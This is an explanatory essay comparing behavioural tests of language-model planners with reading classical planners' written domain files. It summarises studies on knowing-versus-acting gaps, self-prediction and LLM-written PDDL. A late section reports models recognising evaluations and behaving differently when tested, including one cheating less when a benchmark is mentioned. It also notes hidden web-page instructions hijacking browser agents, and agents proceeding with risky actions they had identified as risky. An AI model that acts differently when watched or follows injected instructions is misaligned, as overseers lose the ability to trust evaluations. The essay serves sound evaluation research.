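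The exact wording of the stated assumption matters here. If the model had answered only that driving uses fuel, there would be no contradiction, because most real trucks can make a round trip on one tank. The tester has to ask how much fuel a trip uses before counting the plan as a mismatch. Both conversations also need the same vocabulary, because a predicate like `has_fuel` can itself hint at the rule. (A model that recognises the exercise as a test may also plan more carefully than usual.)

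### Explaining a mismatch

The model may have had the fuel rule available but planned without using it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this the knowing-doing gap. A model can describe the right way to solve a problem, or even write the correct algorithm, and then fail to carry it out.

The question may also have prompted the answer. A model asked to name a requirement for driving will probably name fuel, but it may never account for fuel when nobody asks. Or the plan may just contain a slip, which is more likely in a longer plan.

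Two further tests help to separate these explanations:

| Further test | The rule went unused | The question produced the answer | The plan contained a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the same plan 20 times | Most plans don't refuel | Most plans don't refuel | Only a few plans don't refuel |
| Have the model describe the situation after each step | It notes the empty tank and refuels | It doesn't mention fuel, or leaves the tank full | Most plans refuel, as before |

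If slips affect 10% of plans, the chance of ten or more bad plans out of 20 is less than one in 100,000. The instruction to describe the situation must not mention fuel, because telling the model to keep track of fuel would give it the missing rule. A better plan would then not show that the model already had the rule.

With an open-weight model, a tester can also look in the activations for knowledge that the model's answers don't use, but this evidence is easy to overrate. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B could spot medical hazards in 400 patient cases. The model's answers caught 65 of the 144 hazards, while a linear probe on its activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time. However, physicians had written 132 of the hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient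 messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was written by a physician or came from a real patient would get about 83% of these comparisons right, counting ties as half. The probe's score may therefore partly reflect writing style rather than medical knowledge.

### Kitchen plans with the rules in the prompt

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether models can plan in a kitchen when the prompt contains the kitchen's rules. They collected cooking instructions from two how-to websites, had GPT-5.4 draft definitions of the actions and objects, and corrected these by hand. The resulting domain model has 77 actions and 262 objects. For each of 100 dishes, a language model received the actions' preconditions and effects and had to write a complete plan. The tasks involved about 27 actions on average.

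A program then ran each plan. It recorded every broken precondition as an immediate failure and carried on. After the last step, it checked for latent failures, such as contaminated food or a stove that was still on. For example, a plan might call for slicing raw chicken and then cutting salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step can be carried out, but the salad is unsafe, and no later step can fix it.

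The last two columns of the table show the results when a different prompt made the model check the state, preconditions, effects and possible hazards before each step.

| Model | Plans with any error | Plans with a latent failure | Latent failures per plan | With the checking prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 56% | 1.11 | 0.34 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 32% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 26% |
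| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 29% | 1.06 | 0.30 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% | 1.09 | 0.92 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 48% | 1.66 | 1.23 | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 46% | 1.73 | 1.32 | 24% |

Many immediate failures broke rules given in the prompt. For instance, models often tried to pick up an egg while holding a bowl, although the rules limited the agent to one object at a time. Food safety wasn't covered in the basic instructions, so the models had to apply that knowledge themselves. Lu, Zhang and Zhang didn't ask them separately whether raw chicken contaminates a board. All six models would presumably have answered yes, but without that half of the paired test, the latent failures are only indirect evidence of a mismatch between what the models say and what they do when they plan.

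The 72% reduction overstates what the checking prompt achieved. It measures the drop in the number of failures, while the share of Claude's plans with at least one latent failure fell only from 29% to 20%. GPT-5.4 and Claude also did more reasoning in the second round, because the researchers raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and turned on Claude's thinking mode. The other four models, whose settings stayed the same, had 16% to 26% fewer latent failures.

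Keeping track of the state doesn't explain the fall in latent failures either. When the prompt asked GPT-5.4 only to track the state, immediate failures dropped from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. Adding only the hazard checks halved the latent failures. The full prompt's hazard checks gave examples such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables, the kind of mistake the program checks for. The prompt therefore supplied some of the missing conditions, so the better plans don't show that the models would have thought of them on their own.

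In one test, GPT-5.4 used a method called ReAct, which showed it the new state after each step of its plan. Immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, because the feedback gave no warning of them and replanning added more steps that could go wrong.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, came closer to a full paired test. They ran agents in an environment where a language model simulates the results of using tools, and collected 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. From each case they made three tests:

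- **Knowledge:** The model reads a general description, for example that a user's disk is nearly full and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. It has to answer whether this is risky.
- **Identification:** The model reads the full record of what the user asked and what the agent did, and answers the same question.
- **Execution:** The model takes over just before the risky action and decides what to do next. Another language model scores its actions from 0 to 3 for safety, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

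The table gives the pass rates for seven of the nine models. The last two columns show results from repeating the execution test, first with safety guidelines in the prompt and then with a verifier, which is a second copy of the model that reviews each proposed action.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety prompt | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
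| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Across all nine models, the average pass rate was over 98% for knowledge, 78.2% for identification and 13.3% for execution. The gap between identification and execution was no smaller for more capable models.

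The knowledge scores are probably too high. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that answered yes to everything would have scored 100%. The descriptions also nearly gave away the answer with phrases like "without checking whether they were important". Some correct answers may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than anything the model would have considered while planning.

The execution scores probably understate how safely the models act in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong. Even so, GPT-4o recognised the risk in 81% of the records but acted safely in only 9% of the same situations.

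Safety guidelines raised the average execution score from 14% to 45% for the eight models that Tang and colleagues tried them on, and the verifier raised it to 69%. Average helpfulness scores rose too, so the models weren't just refusing to act. Before reviewing an action, the verifier received a more general description of the situation, similar to those in the knowledge test. It could therefore use knowledge that the same model had failed to apply as an agent.

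Tang and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They think it may be because developers train models to be safe mainly in conversations, and this training carries over poorly to tool use.

### Reporting a wall and walking into it

The gap between knowledge and action can also appear in a single move. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid and chose to move up, down, left or right.

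Their measure compares the model's move with the best move according to its own estimated beliefs and preferences. Linear and non-linear probes on its activations estimate where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. A separate program infers from its choices how much it values each situation. If *V*(*a*) is the value of the situation that move *a* leads to, and E is the average over the situations the model might be in, the belief-action gap is

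*R* = max E[*V*(*a*′)] − E[*V*(*a*)],

where the maximum is over the four possible moves *a*′.

Suppose the probes indicate that the model believes it is in cell A with probability 0.75 and in cell B with probability 0.25. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, so it is worth 1.5 on average. Moving left is worth 1 from either cell. If up is the best move and the model moves left, the gap between the values of the two moves is 0.5. A gap of 0 means that the model chose the best move given its beliefs, even if those beliefs were wrong.

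The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to choose before reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Judging by the probes, this drop did not come from a clearer representation of the grid. In situations that were not in their training data, the probes identified the model's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards.

The size of the fall is uncertain. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two figures may not be on quite the same scale. The values from before reasoning also predicted only 29% of the model's moves in new situations, compared with 25% for random guessing.

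The clearest examples compare the model's moves with its answers and don't depend on probes. In three cases, the model walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that there was a wall in that direction. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is. The model also chose its moves partly at random, so the researchers would have to repeat the decisions to rule out chance errors. They warn that a separate question may draw out information that the model didn't use when it chose the move.

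Tests during the model's reasoning suggest that wrong beliefs are not the main cause of its bad moves. The researchers stopped the model at intermediate points, forced it to choose a move and asked it about the grid. Its preferred move changed from good to bad in 161 instances, and in 66 of these it still answered all six questions about the current situation correctly.

### Newer models

The models in the risk study all date from early 2025 or before, and gpt-oss-20b is small. The best evidence on stronger models comes from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tasks, an agent has to cancel a flight booked under the name Sophia Silva. The agent's search returns one reservation but a match count of two. An agent that cancels that reservation is assuming it's the right one.

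Across 16 such tasks, 23 of 36 earlier models acted on the record they saw in more than half of their runs. Most of the 36 could report the number of matches when the researchers asked in a separate run, but most of the models that could do so still acted on the record they saw at least a quarter of the time. Llama 4 Maverick gave the right number every time and still acted every time.

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never did this in 80 runs each. They looked up the second record and nearly always asked the user which one to cancel, so the mismatch is gone in these models, at least on this task.

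They were less careful when the warning was harder to notice. In another version, the search returned one reservation, and only the search tool's description mentioned that the tool always returns just the first match. When two records matched, Claude Opus 5.5 acted in 38% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 68% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 81%. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask these models about the limit separately, so we don't know whether they overlooked it or noticed it and acted anyway.

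Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, used questions with a hidden obstacle, such as a request to plan a stop at a petrol station to refuel a battery-electric car. Each question included distances, prices or other figures that could lead the model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of the 1,145 questions, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The researchers had revised the questions until a strong model failed them, so these percentages don't apply to everyday requests.

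Their results also add another explanation, which is that a model can notice the problem and carry on regardless. GPT-5.5 pointed out the obstacle and then did the task anyway in 21.7% of the questions, and GLM-5.1 did so in 44%. Models that had gone along with the request could often answer correctly when Wu and colleagues asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task. A tester should therefore read any reasoning or comments that come with a plan. If the model writes that the tank will be empty and then plans to drive anyway, asking it again whether driving needs fuel won't help.

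### When to ask for the assumptions

These mismatches may come mostly from giving the model too little time or guidance, and there is good evidence for this. Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by about 43%, and safety guidelines roughly tripled the share of safe actions. When a reservation task had two matches, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high cut the share of runs in which it acted on one of them from 95% to 3%. It still acted almost every time when there was only one match, so it had become better at telling the two cases apart, not just more cautious.

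Guidance in the prompt is less dependable. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to stop and ask if more than one record fits the user's description. With a count of two matches, the 36 earlier models acted in 9% of runs on average, down from 54%. But 16 of them also acted less often when only one record matched, and only seven clearly used the instruction to tell the two cases apart. A tester who tried only cases with two matches would have overestimated the other models' understanding.

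An instruction that works in a short prompt may also fail in a long one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a set of reasoning instructions led to the right answer to the car-wash question every time in a prompt of about ten lines, but 0% to 30% of the time in a 60-line prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

In the paired test, the planner should therefore have the same prompt, tools and reasoning effort as it will in use. If it plans at low effort in practice, a test at high effort will miss mismatches. The questions about assumptions can go in a separate conversation, where they won't affect the plan.

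Someone who wants a better plan rather than a measurement should instead ask for the assumptions in the planning conversation, before the model commits to its steps. In the grid experiment, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, so an explanation at the end may come too late to change anything. Earlier text can have a strong effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or higher. This also makes asking first risky, because a false assumption in the reasoning could steer the plan just as easily as a true one. A person should check the list of assumptions before the model plans from it.

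Asking the model about its assumptions first also changes how it plans. If it refuels only after someone has asked it about fuel, the test result applies only to a system where the model is always asked about fuel before it plans.

Even then, the finished plan needs to be checked against the list. *MetaAct* (2026) found that putting a rule in an agent's prompt left the number of violations largely unchanged. Turning the same rule into a program that blocks forbidden actions reduced violations to 1% in a simulated online shop and to zero in a simulated science laboratory. For a delivery truck, the program could refuse any second trip without a refuelling stop, but someone has to get the fuel rule right first.

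### Asking the model to predict its own behaviour

Asking the model what it would do, for example whether it would check the fuel before a second trip, would take less work than having it write a plan. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate such predictions are. They used nine sets of behavioural tests, on behaviours such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each model, they measured how closely different predictions correlated with its actual behaviour across situations. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

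| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

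Models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that such answers mostly reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They also found that models were biased in their own favour, predicting rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent on tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour. The leading models were not detectably more accurate about themselves than smaller ones.

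Other studies also find only a weak link between what models say about themselves and what they do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too often, and had people rate the models' responses. The average correlation between the questionnaire answers and the ratings was 0.09. Models described their wordiness more accurately, with a correlation of 0.40. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) is somewhat more positive. It found that current models have measurable skill at predicting their own behaviour, including whether a change to the prompt would alter it, and that training improves this skill. The improvement does not seem to come from any special access to the causes of their outputs.

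These studies asked models about their own habits, which is different from asking what a truck needs in order to drive. A model can describe the fuel rule correctly and still be wrong about whether it will follow that rule. Its description of the rule is therefore useful, but its statement that it will check the fuel adds very little.

Requesting 20 plans and counting how many include refuelling measures the behaviour directly. The plans should be for the real task, not one that resembles it. Blandfort and Pawar measured models' behaviour in new scenarios generated from descriptions of the original tests, and found a correlation of only 0.14 with the models' behaviour in those tests.

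## How test results compare with reading a written domain model

By asking for 20 plans, a tester can see how often a model leaves out refueling on one route. Someone who reads the delivery file can see that no truck can make a second trip, and that conclusion covers every plan a classical planner could produce from the file. But the file can be wrong about the world, and testers can examine parts of a system that no file describes.

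### Conditions nobody has named

Test questions cover only the conditions that the tester thinks of. Someone reading the delivery file also has to notice that it has no predicate for closed roads, but they can compare its complete list of predicates with what they know about deliveries, and nobody can get such a list for a language model.

A tester can avoid hinting at a condition by putting the model in a situation where the condition matters and watching what the model does. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 such scenarios, in which a user asks an agent to do something on a simulated iPhone but leaves out a requirement.

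In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's AirPods. The agent has to connect the AirPods, switch the phone to mono so that both people hear the full sound, and centre the balance, which is set far to one side. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to make sure it is playing at the end. The agent can discover all this by checking the phone's settings. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, following written rules that the agent can't see, and the agent passes only if it meets every requirement on a list.

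The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, although it met 73% of the requirements in an average scenario. Everyday failure rates should be much lower, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, and newer models may do better. One recurring reason agents met only some of the requirements was that they acted before looking for relevant facts, such as a clash in the user's calendar.

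These scenarios test whether an agent thinks of a condition without a hint, but a person had to think of it first. Two experts had to agree with the author that users would expect each requirement. An agent that ignored a requirement nobody had listed would still pass.

### What 300 passed tests establish

Suppose a tester draws 300 situations at random from the deliveries a model will have to plan, and the model handles the fuel rule correctly in all of them. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%:

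(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* tests without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A failure rate of 1% matters a great deal in a long plan. If each of 40 steps has an independent 1% chance of failing, the whole plan fails 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ of the time, or about one time in three. The table shows how many tests it takes to do better:

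| Tests without a failure | Highest likely failure rate per step | Same limit for a 40-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1% |

Running 12,000 tests is feasible if a program can score the answers, but it is harder to make the tests resemble the situations the model will meet. In the chess experiments, a model that almost never broke a rule in ordinary games made an error in nearly every game against an opponent that looked for its mistakes.

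A random sample can also miss rare conditions. If a road is closed on one trip in 200, there is a 22% chance that 300 randomly chosen trips include no closure. Asking one question in 300 different wordings doesn't count as 300 independent tests, because a model can repeat the same mistake across wordings.

### Testing a machine from the outside

Even cleverly chosen tests may not remove the remaining doubt. In 1956, Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states, where an experimenter can supply inputs and observe outputs but can't look inside. He proved that no experiment can single out one such machine from all the others, because some other machine would always have given the same results. A further experiment could tell those two machines apart.

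For example, a controller might make truck t1 refuel before each of its first 1,000 trips and never again. A tester who stops after 1,000 trips can't distinguish this controller from one that makes the truck refuel before every trip.

The tester can rule out this faulty controller if they know that the machine has at most 12 states, because the controller would need far more states to count the trips. Moore also proved that if two states of a machine with *n* states behave differently, some sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs reveals the difference. One can treat two machines with 12 states each as a single machine with 24 states, so if the two machines behave differently, some sequence of at most 23 inputs reveals it.

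In 1978, Tsun Chow turned this idea into a method for testing software. It takes a specification and an upper bound on the number of states the program could have, and produces a finite set of tests that only a correct program can pass. The method assumes that the program always responds to the same inputs in the same way and that the tester can reset it.

Each extra state that the bound allows the program to have multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. With one truck, one package and two locations, the delivery domain has eight possible actions, so allowing for five extra states would multiply the number of tests by about 8⁵, or 32,768.

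Nobody has a useful bound for a language model. Its answer can depend on every word in the conversation, and even a ten-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10³⁰ possible versions. Language models also vary their answers to the same prompt, which breaks Chow's other assumption. (The Agent Interrogation Algorithm can guarantee equivalence because it assumes that fixed rules, written in the user's predicates, govern the agent.)

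Someone with the delivery file doesn't need to guess a bound, because the file allows only 12 states with these objects. A program can check every action in all of them in an instant.

### Answers that change

A domain file changes only when someone edits it, and comparing versions shows exactly what changed. A test result applies only to the model, prompt and settings the tester used.

Updates can make a large difference, and newer models aren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the iPhone scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. The margins of error are about six or seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. A company that had tested its agent with GPT-5 and then switched to GPT-5.1 would have had to repeat the tests to discover the drop.

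A model's answers can also change from one conversation to the next, and making them more consistent doesn't necessarily make them a better guide to what it will do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that giving a model a persona made its descriptions of itself more consistent across conversations but did not make its behaviour match them.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may plan differently when it is being tested, because it can often tell a test from real use, whereas a classical planner plans the same way whether or not it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

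That study asked the models directly, so it measured only whether they can recognise a test. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes their behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and others in which recognising a test did affect behaviour. Even the possibility of such an effect can undermine a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

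Some models behave more safely when told they are being tested. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues measured how often hidden instructions on web pages hijacked browser agents. Telling the agents they were being evaluated lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark. Adding unrelated text of the same length had no such effect.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what it measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A model's beliefs about what a test measures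 may therefore matter more than whether it notices the test.

The effect may be growing in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

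Anthropic's audit of the related Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed.

None of these studies tested assumptions about a task, but questions about assumptions are easy to recognise as a test, because no dispatcher would ask whether a truck with an empty tank can drive. A model might guess that the tester is looking for caution and add refuelling stops that it would leave out in real use. Since recognising the test can improve or worsen the results, the tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Comparing the tests with records of real use is safer. If the model forgets to refuel in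 2% of test plans and 10% of real ones, the tests are a poor guide to how it plans in real use.

### Whether the plan has to follow the rules

A person who reads a classical planner's domain file sees the rules that determine its plans, so one correction to the file applies to every later plan.

Unlike a planner that runs on a written domain model, a language model can break the rules it is given. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) found that language models' plans routinely broke constraints in their instructions, for example by walking through walls. To address this, they found the first illegal step in a failed plan and added a short example to the prompt showing the right behaviour at that point.

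With 60 training examples, this method produced valid plans 89% of the time on an 8×8 grid, compared with 59% for the best alternative. That is a large improvement, but 11% of its plans still failed. In a PDDL file, one precondition on the move action would rule out walking through walls in every plan.

### Where reading fails

A planner follows a false rule just as strictly as a true one. When Laule and colleagues had DeepSeek v4 Flash write domain and problem files for 106 planning problems, a classical planner found a plan for 104 of them. Nine of these plans then failed in the simulated environments that enforce the real rules, although each was valid according to its own file. (One or two may have failed for another reason, because a language model translated the plans into the simulator's commands, and this step went wrong about 2% of the time.)

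Names can hide mistakes from a reader. A person will probably take `has_fuel` to mean that the truck has enough fuel for the trip, but to the planner the name is only a label. If the company's software marks the fact as true for any truck whose tank isn't empty, the file will look right and some trucks will run out of fuel on the way. The reader needs to find out how the facts get their values as well as read the rules.

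Long files are another problem, because even a clear file offers little protection against false assumptions if nobody reads it. The ten competition domains that Liu and colleagues used range from 14 preconditions and effects to 109. Most people could check 14 carefully, but few would give the same attention to a file the size of SIMMER's, which has 77 kitchen actions.

Reading every line still doesn't reveal everything the lines allow, such as the pointless drive from the depot to the depot. The reader can also give the planner a goal that should be impossible, such as delivering a package with a truck that starts with an empty tank. If the planner finds a plan, the file probably lacks a rule, and the plan shows where to look. This is also a test, but in a small domain the planner can search every possibility, so if it finds no plan, none exists under the file's rules.

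### What a test can reach and a file cannot

The best argument for behavioural tests is that they examine the system that will do the work. A domain file covers only the planned actions. Other software has to interpret the customer's request, turn each step of the plan into commands and send them to the truck. A fault in any of this software can ruin a delivery even if every line of the file is correct.

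A trial in the real environment can also reveal a condition that nobody has thought of. A closed road will stop the truck whether or not anyone has written a predicate for closed roads. In the PocketOS case, deleting a dummy volume with its own backups could have shown that the backups disappeared too. Questions can't reveal such conditions, and neither can simulators, which enforce only the rules that somebody has put into them.

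Tests also measure how often something goes wrong, which a reader can't learn from a file that only defines what is possible. The delivery file allows the drive from the depot to the depot, but that drive only makes a plan longer, so a planner that looks for short plans is unlikely to include it. A reader might spend an hour removing harmless gaps like this one, when tests on real deliveries would show which gaps cause trouble.

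For many jobs, nobody could write a complete domain model. The iPhone scenarios draw on a library of 303 actions, and what counts as a good result depends on who is using the phone and why. "Delete old documents to free up space" normally excludes files from current projects and files with no backup, and a reasonable person could add many more exceptions. When there is no domain model to read, someone who wants to know what an agent assumes has to test it.

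### Letting the language model write the file

A language model knows a lot about trucks and kitchens but may not follow its own rules, while a classical planner follows its file exactly but knows nothing else. One can combine them so that the language model writes the domain model and the planner uses it:

1. The language model drafts a domain file from a description of the task.
2. A program checks the syntax, and a classical planner tries the file on sample problems.
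3. A person who knows the task reads the draft, or an English translation of it, and corrects it.
4. For each new job, the language model turns the situation and the goal into a problem file.
5. The classical planner finds a plan, and a checker such as VAL can confirm it.

The first step turns many of the language model's implicit assumptions into stated ones. By the last step, the stated assumptions determine the plan, so the plan can't contradict them.

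Early results for the first step looked good. In *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write several drafts of each domain file. They kept the drafts to which the model assigned the highest probability, then had language models criticise and revise them repeatedly. The method succeeded on 85.2% of domains when it started from a prose description, compared with 41.7% for OpenAI's o1, and on 71.4% when it started from a PDDL problem file, compared with 33.7% for o1.

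When Laule and colleagues tried an adapted version of this method with DeepSeek v4 Flash, only 34.9% of the problems ended in a working plan, and about half of the attempts didn't produce valid PDDL. Their test was harder because the plan had to work in a simulated environment. They also had to change how the method chooses among drafts, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the original method.

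Laule and colleagues' own system, PDDLCoder, did much better. It solved 95 of the 106 problems, compared with 79 when the same model reasoned step by step and planned directly. The advantage varied a lot between domains:

| Domain | Problems | Solved with a domain file | Solved by planning directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Hanoi | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| Ring and Peg | 30 | 93% | 97% |
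| Satellite | 36 | 94% | 56% |

Satellite accounts for 14 of the 16 additional problems that PDDLCoder solved. Writing a domain file seems to help most when problems are large. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest. PDDLCoder also needs a capable language model. It solved 56 problems with gpt-oss-120b and none with Llama 4 Scout. Laule and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

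### Why a person still has to correct the draft

These experiments left out the design's third step, in which a person corrects the files. That step matters because automatic checks tend to miss the most common serious mistake, a missing precondition. Liu and colleagues' system, for instance, stops using planners' feedback to revise a domain file as soon as one planner can solve a sample problem. A file with too few preconditions passes this check easily.

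The system can catch such a file only if it has information about what should be impossible. A person can supply this by reading the draft or by giving examples of plans that should fail, such as two trips on one tank. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested whether language models could repair faulty files using such examples. In the best set-up with examples of good and bad plans in the prompt, the repaired files handled an average of 92% of those plans correctly.

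The models sometimes produced a file that still allowed a plan they had been told should fail. A program can detect this by rerunning the examples after each repair. The person then needs to check only the cases that remain wrong, although a file that passes every example may still lack a rule that the examples don't cover.

### What the combined design costs

PDDLCoder averaged about 173,000 input tokens and 33,000 output tokens per problem. Direct planning averaged about 2,500 input tokens and 7,400 output tokens, so writing the files took roughly 70 times as much input and more than four times as much output. Much of this went into writing a new domain file for every problem. A delivery business whose rules rarely change could write the file once and reuse it.

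Expert time is probably the larger cost for such a business. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) notes that experts still have to help develop the domain model and update it when requirements change. In its example of computer game testing, developers write a domain model once and revise it only after a major change to the game. Each test still needs its own problem description, which the paper uses a language model to produce.

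That translation can go wrong too. Suppose a customer wants a package by noon, but the domain file has no predicates for time. If the language model drops the deadline, the planner will return a correct plan for a goal without the deadline. The paper's system therefore alerts users when the domain model can't express their request.

The combined design also loses some of the language model's common sense, such as the rule about trapped rings that DeepSeek usually followed but often left out of its files. A classical planner uses only what is in the file, so a missing rule can do more damage here than when the language model plans for itself. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, keep more of that common sense by letting the language model keep planning, while a small learned model predicts what each action will change and provides an outline for the plan. This raised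 success rates on four benchmarks and reduced the errors that spread from imagined states. But the small model is a trained network, so people can't read its rules as they can a PDDL file's.

Even with perfect rules, a plan can fail because the starting facts are wrong. In *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, Qu (2026) addresses this by recording the facts an agent has observed separately from those a language model has only predicted. The agent can use predictions to discard unpromising plans, but it commits to a plan only if its observations, and what follows from them, establish every precondition.

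If the rules and the initial observations are right, and each fact *p* that the agent checks later has at most a probability ε(*p*) of being wrong, then

P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(*p*).

With ten such facts and an error rate of at most 0.5% each, the plan is feasible at least 95% of the time. Mistaken predictions don't affect this figure, because the agent never relies on predictions when it commits to a plan. However, checking takes work, such as sending someone to the depot to read a fuel gauge.

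### Tests and reading side by side

The right-hand column of this table also applies to the combined design if a person reads the file and a classical planner does the planning.

| | Testing a language model | Reading a classical planner's domain model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Questions miss conditions that nobody has named, though real trials may reveal them | The file lists every condition the planner uses, but the reader has to notice what is missing |
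| Coverage | Passed tests limit the failure rate in similar situations | The rules cover every possible plan, but their consequences can be hard to see |
| Stability | Results may change with the prompt or a model update | The rules stay the same until someone edits them |
| Test recognition | It can make results look better or worse | It doesn't affect the planner |
| Causal role | The model can break rules that it states correctly | The planner has to follow the file |
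| Agreement with the world | Real trials can expose a false assumption | A false rule can look correct |
| Parts of the system covered | Tests can include tools and the execution of the plan | The file covers only the planned actions |
| Main cost | Designing tests and repeating them after updates | Expert time to write, correct and maintain the file |
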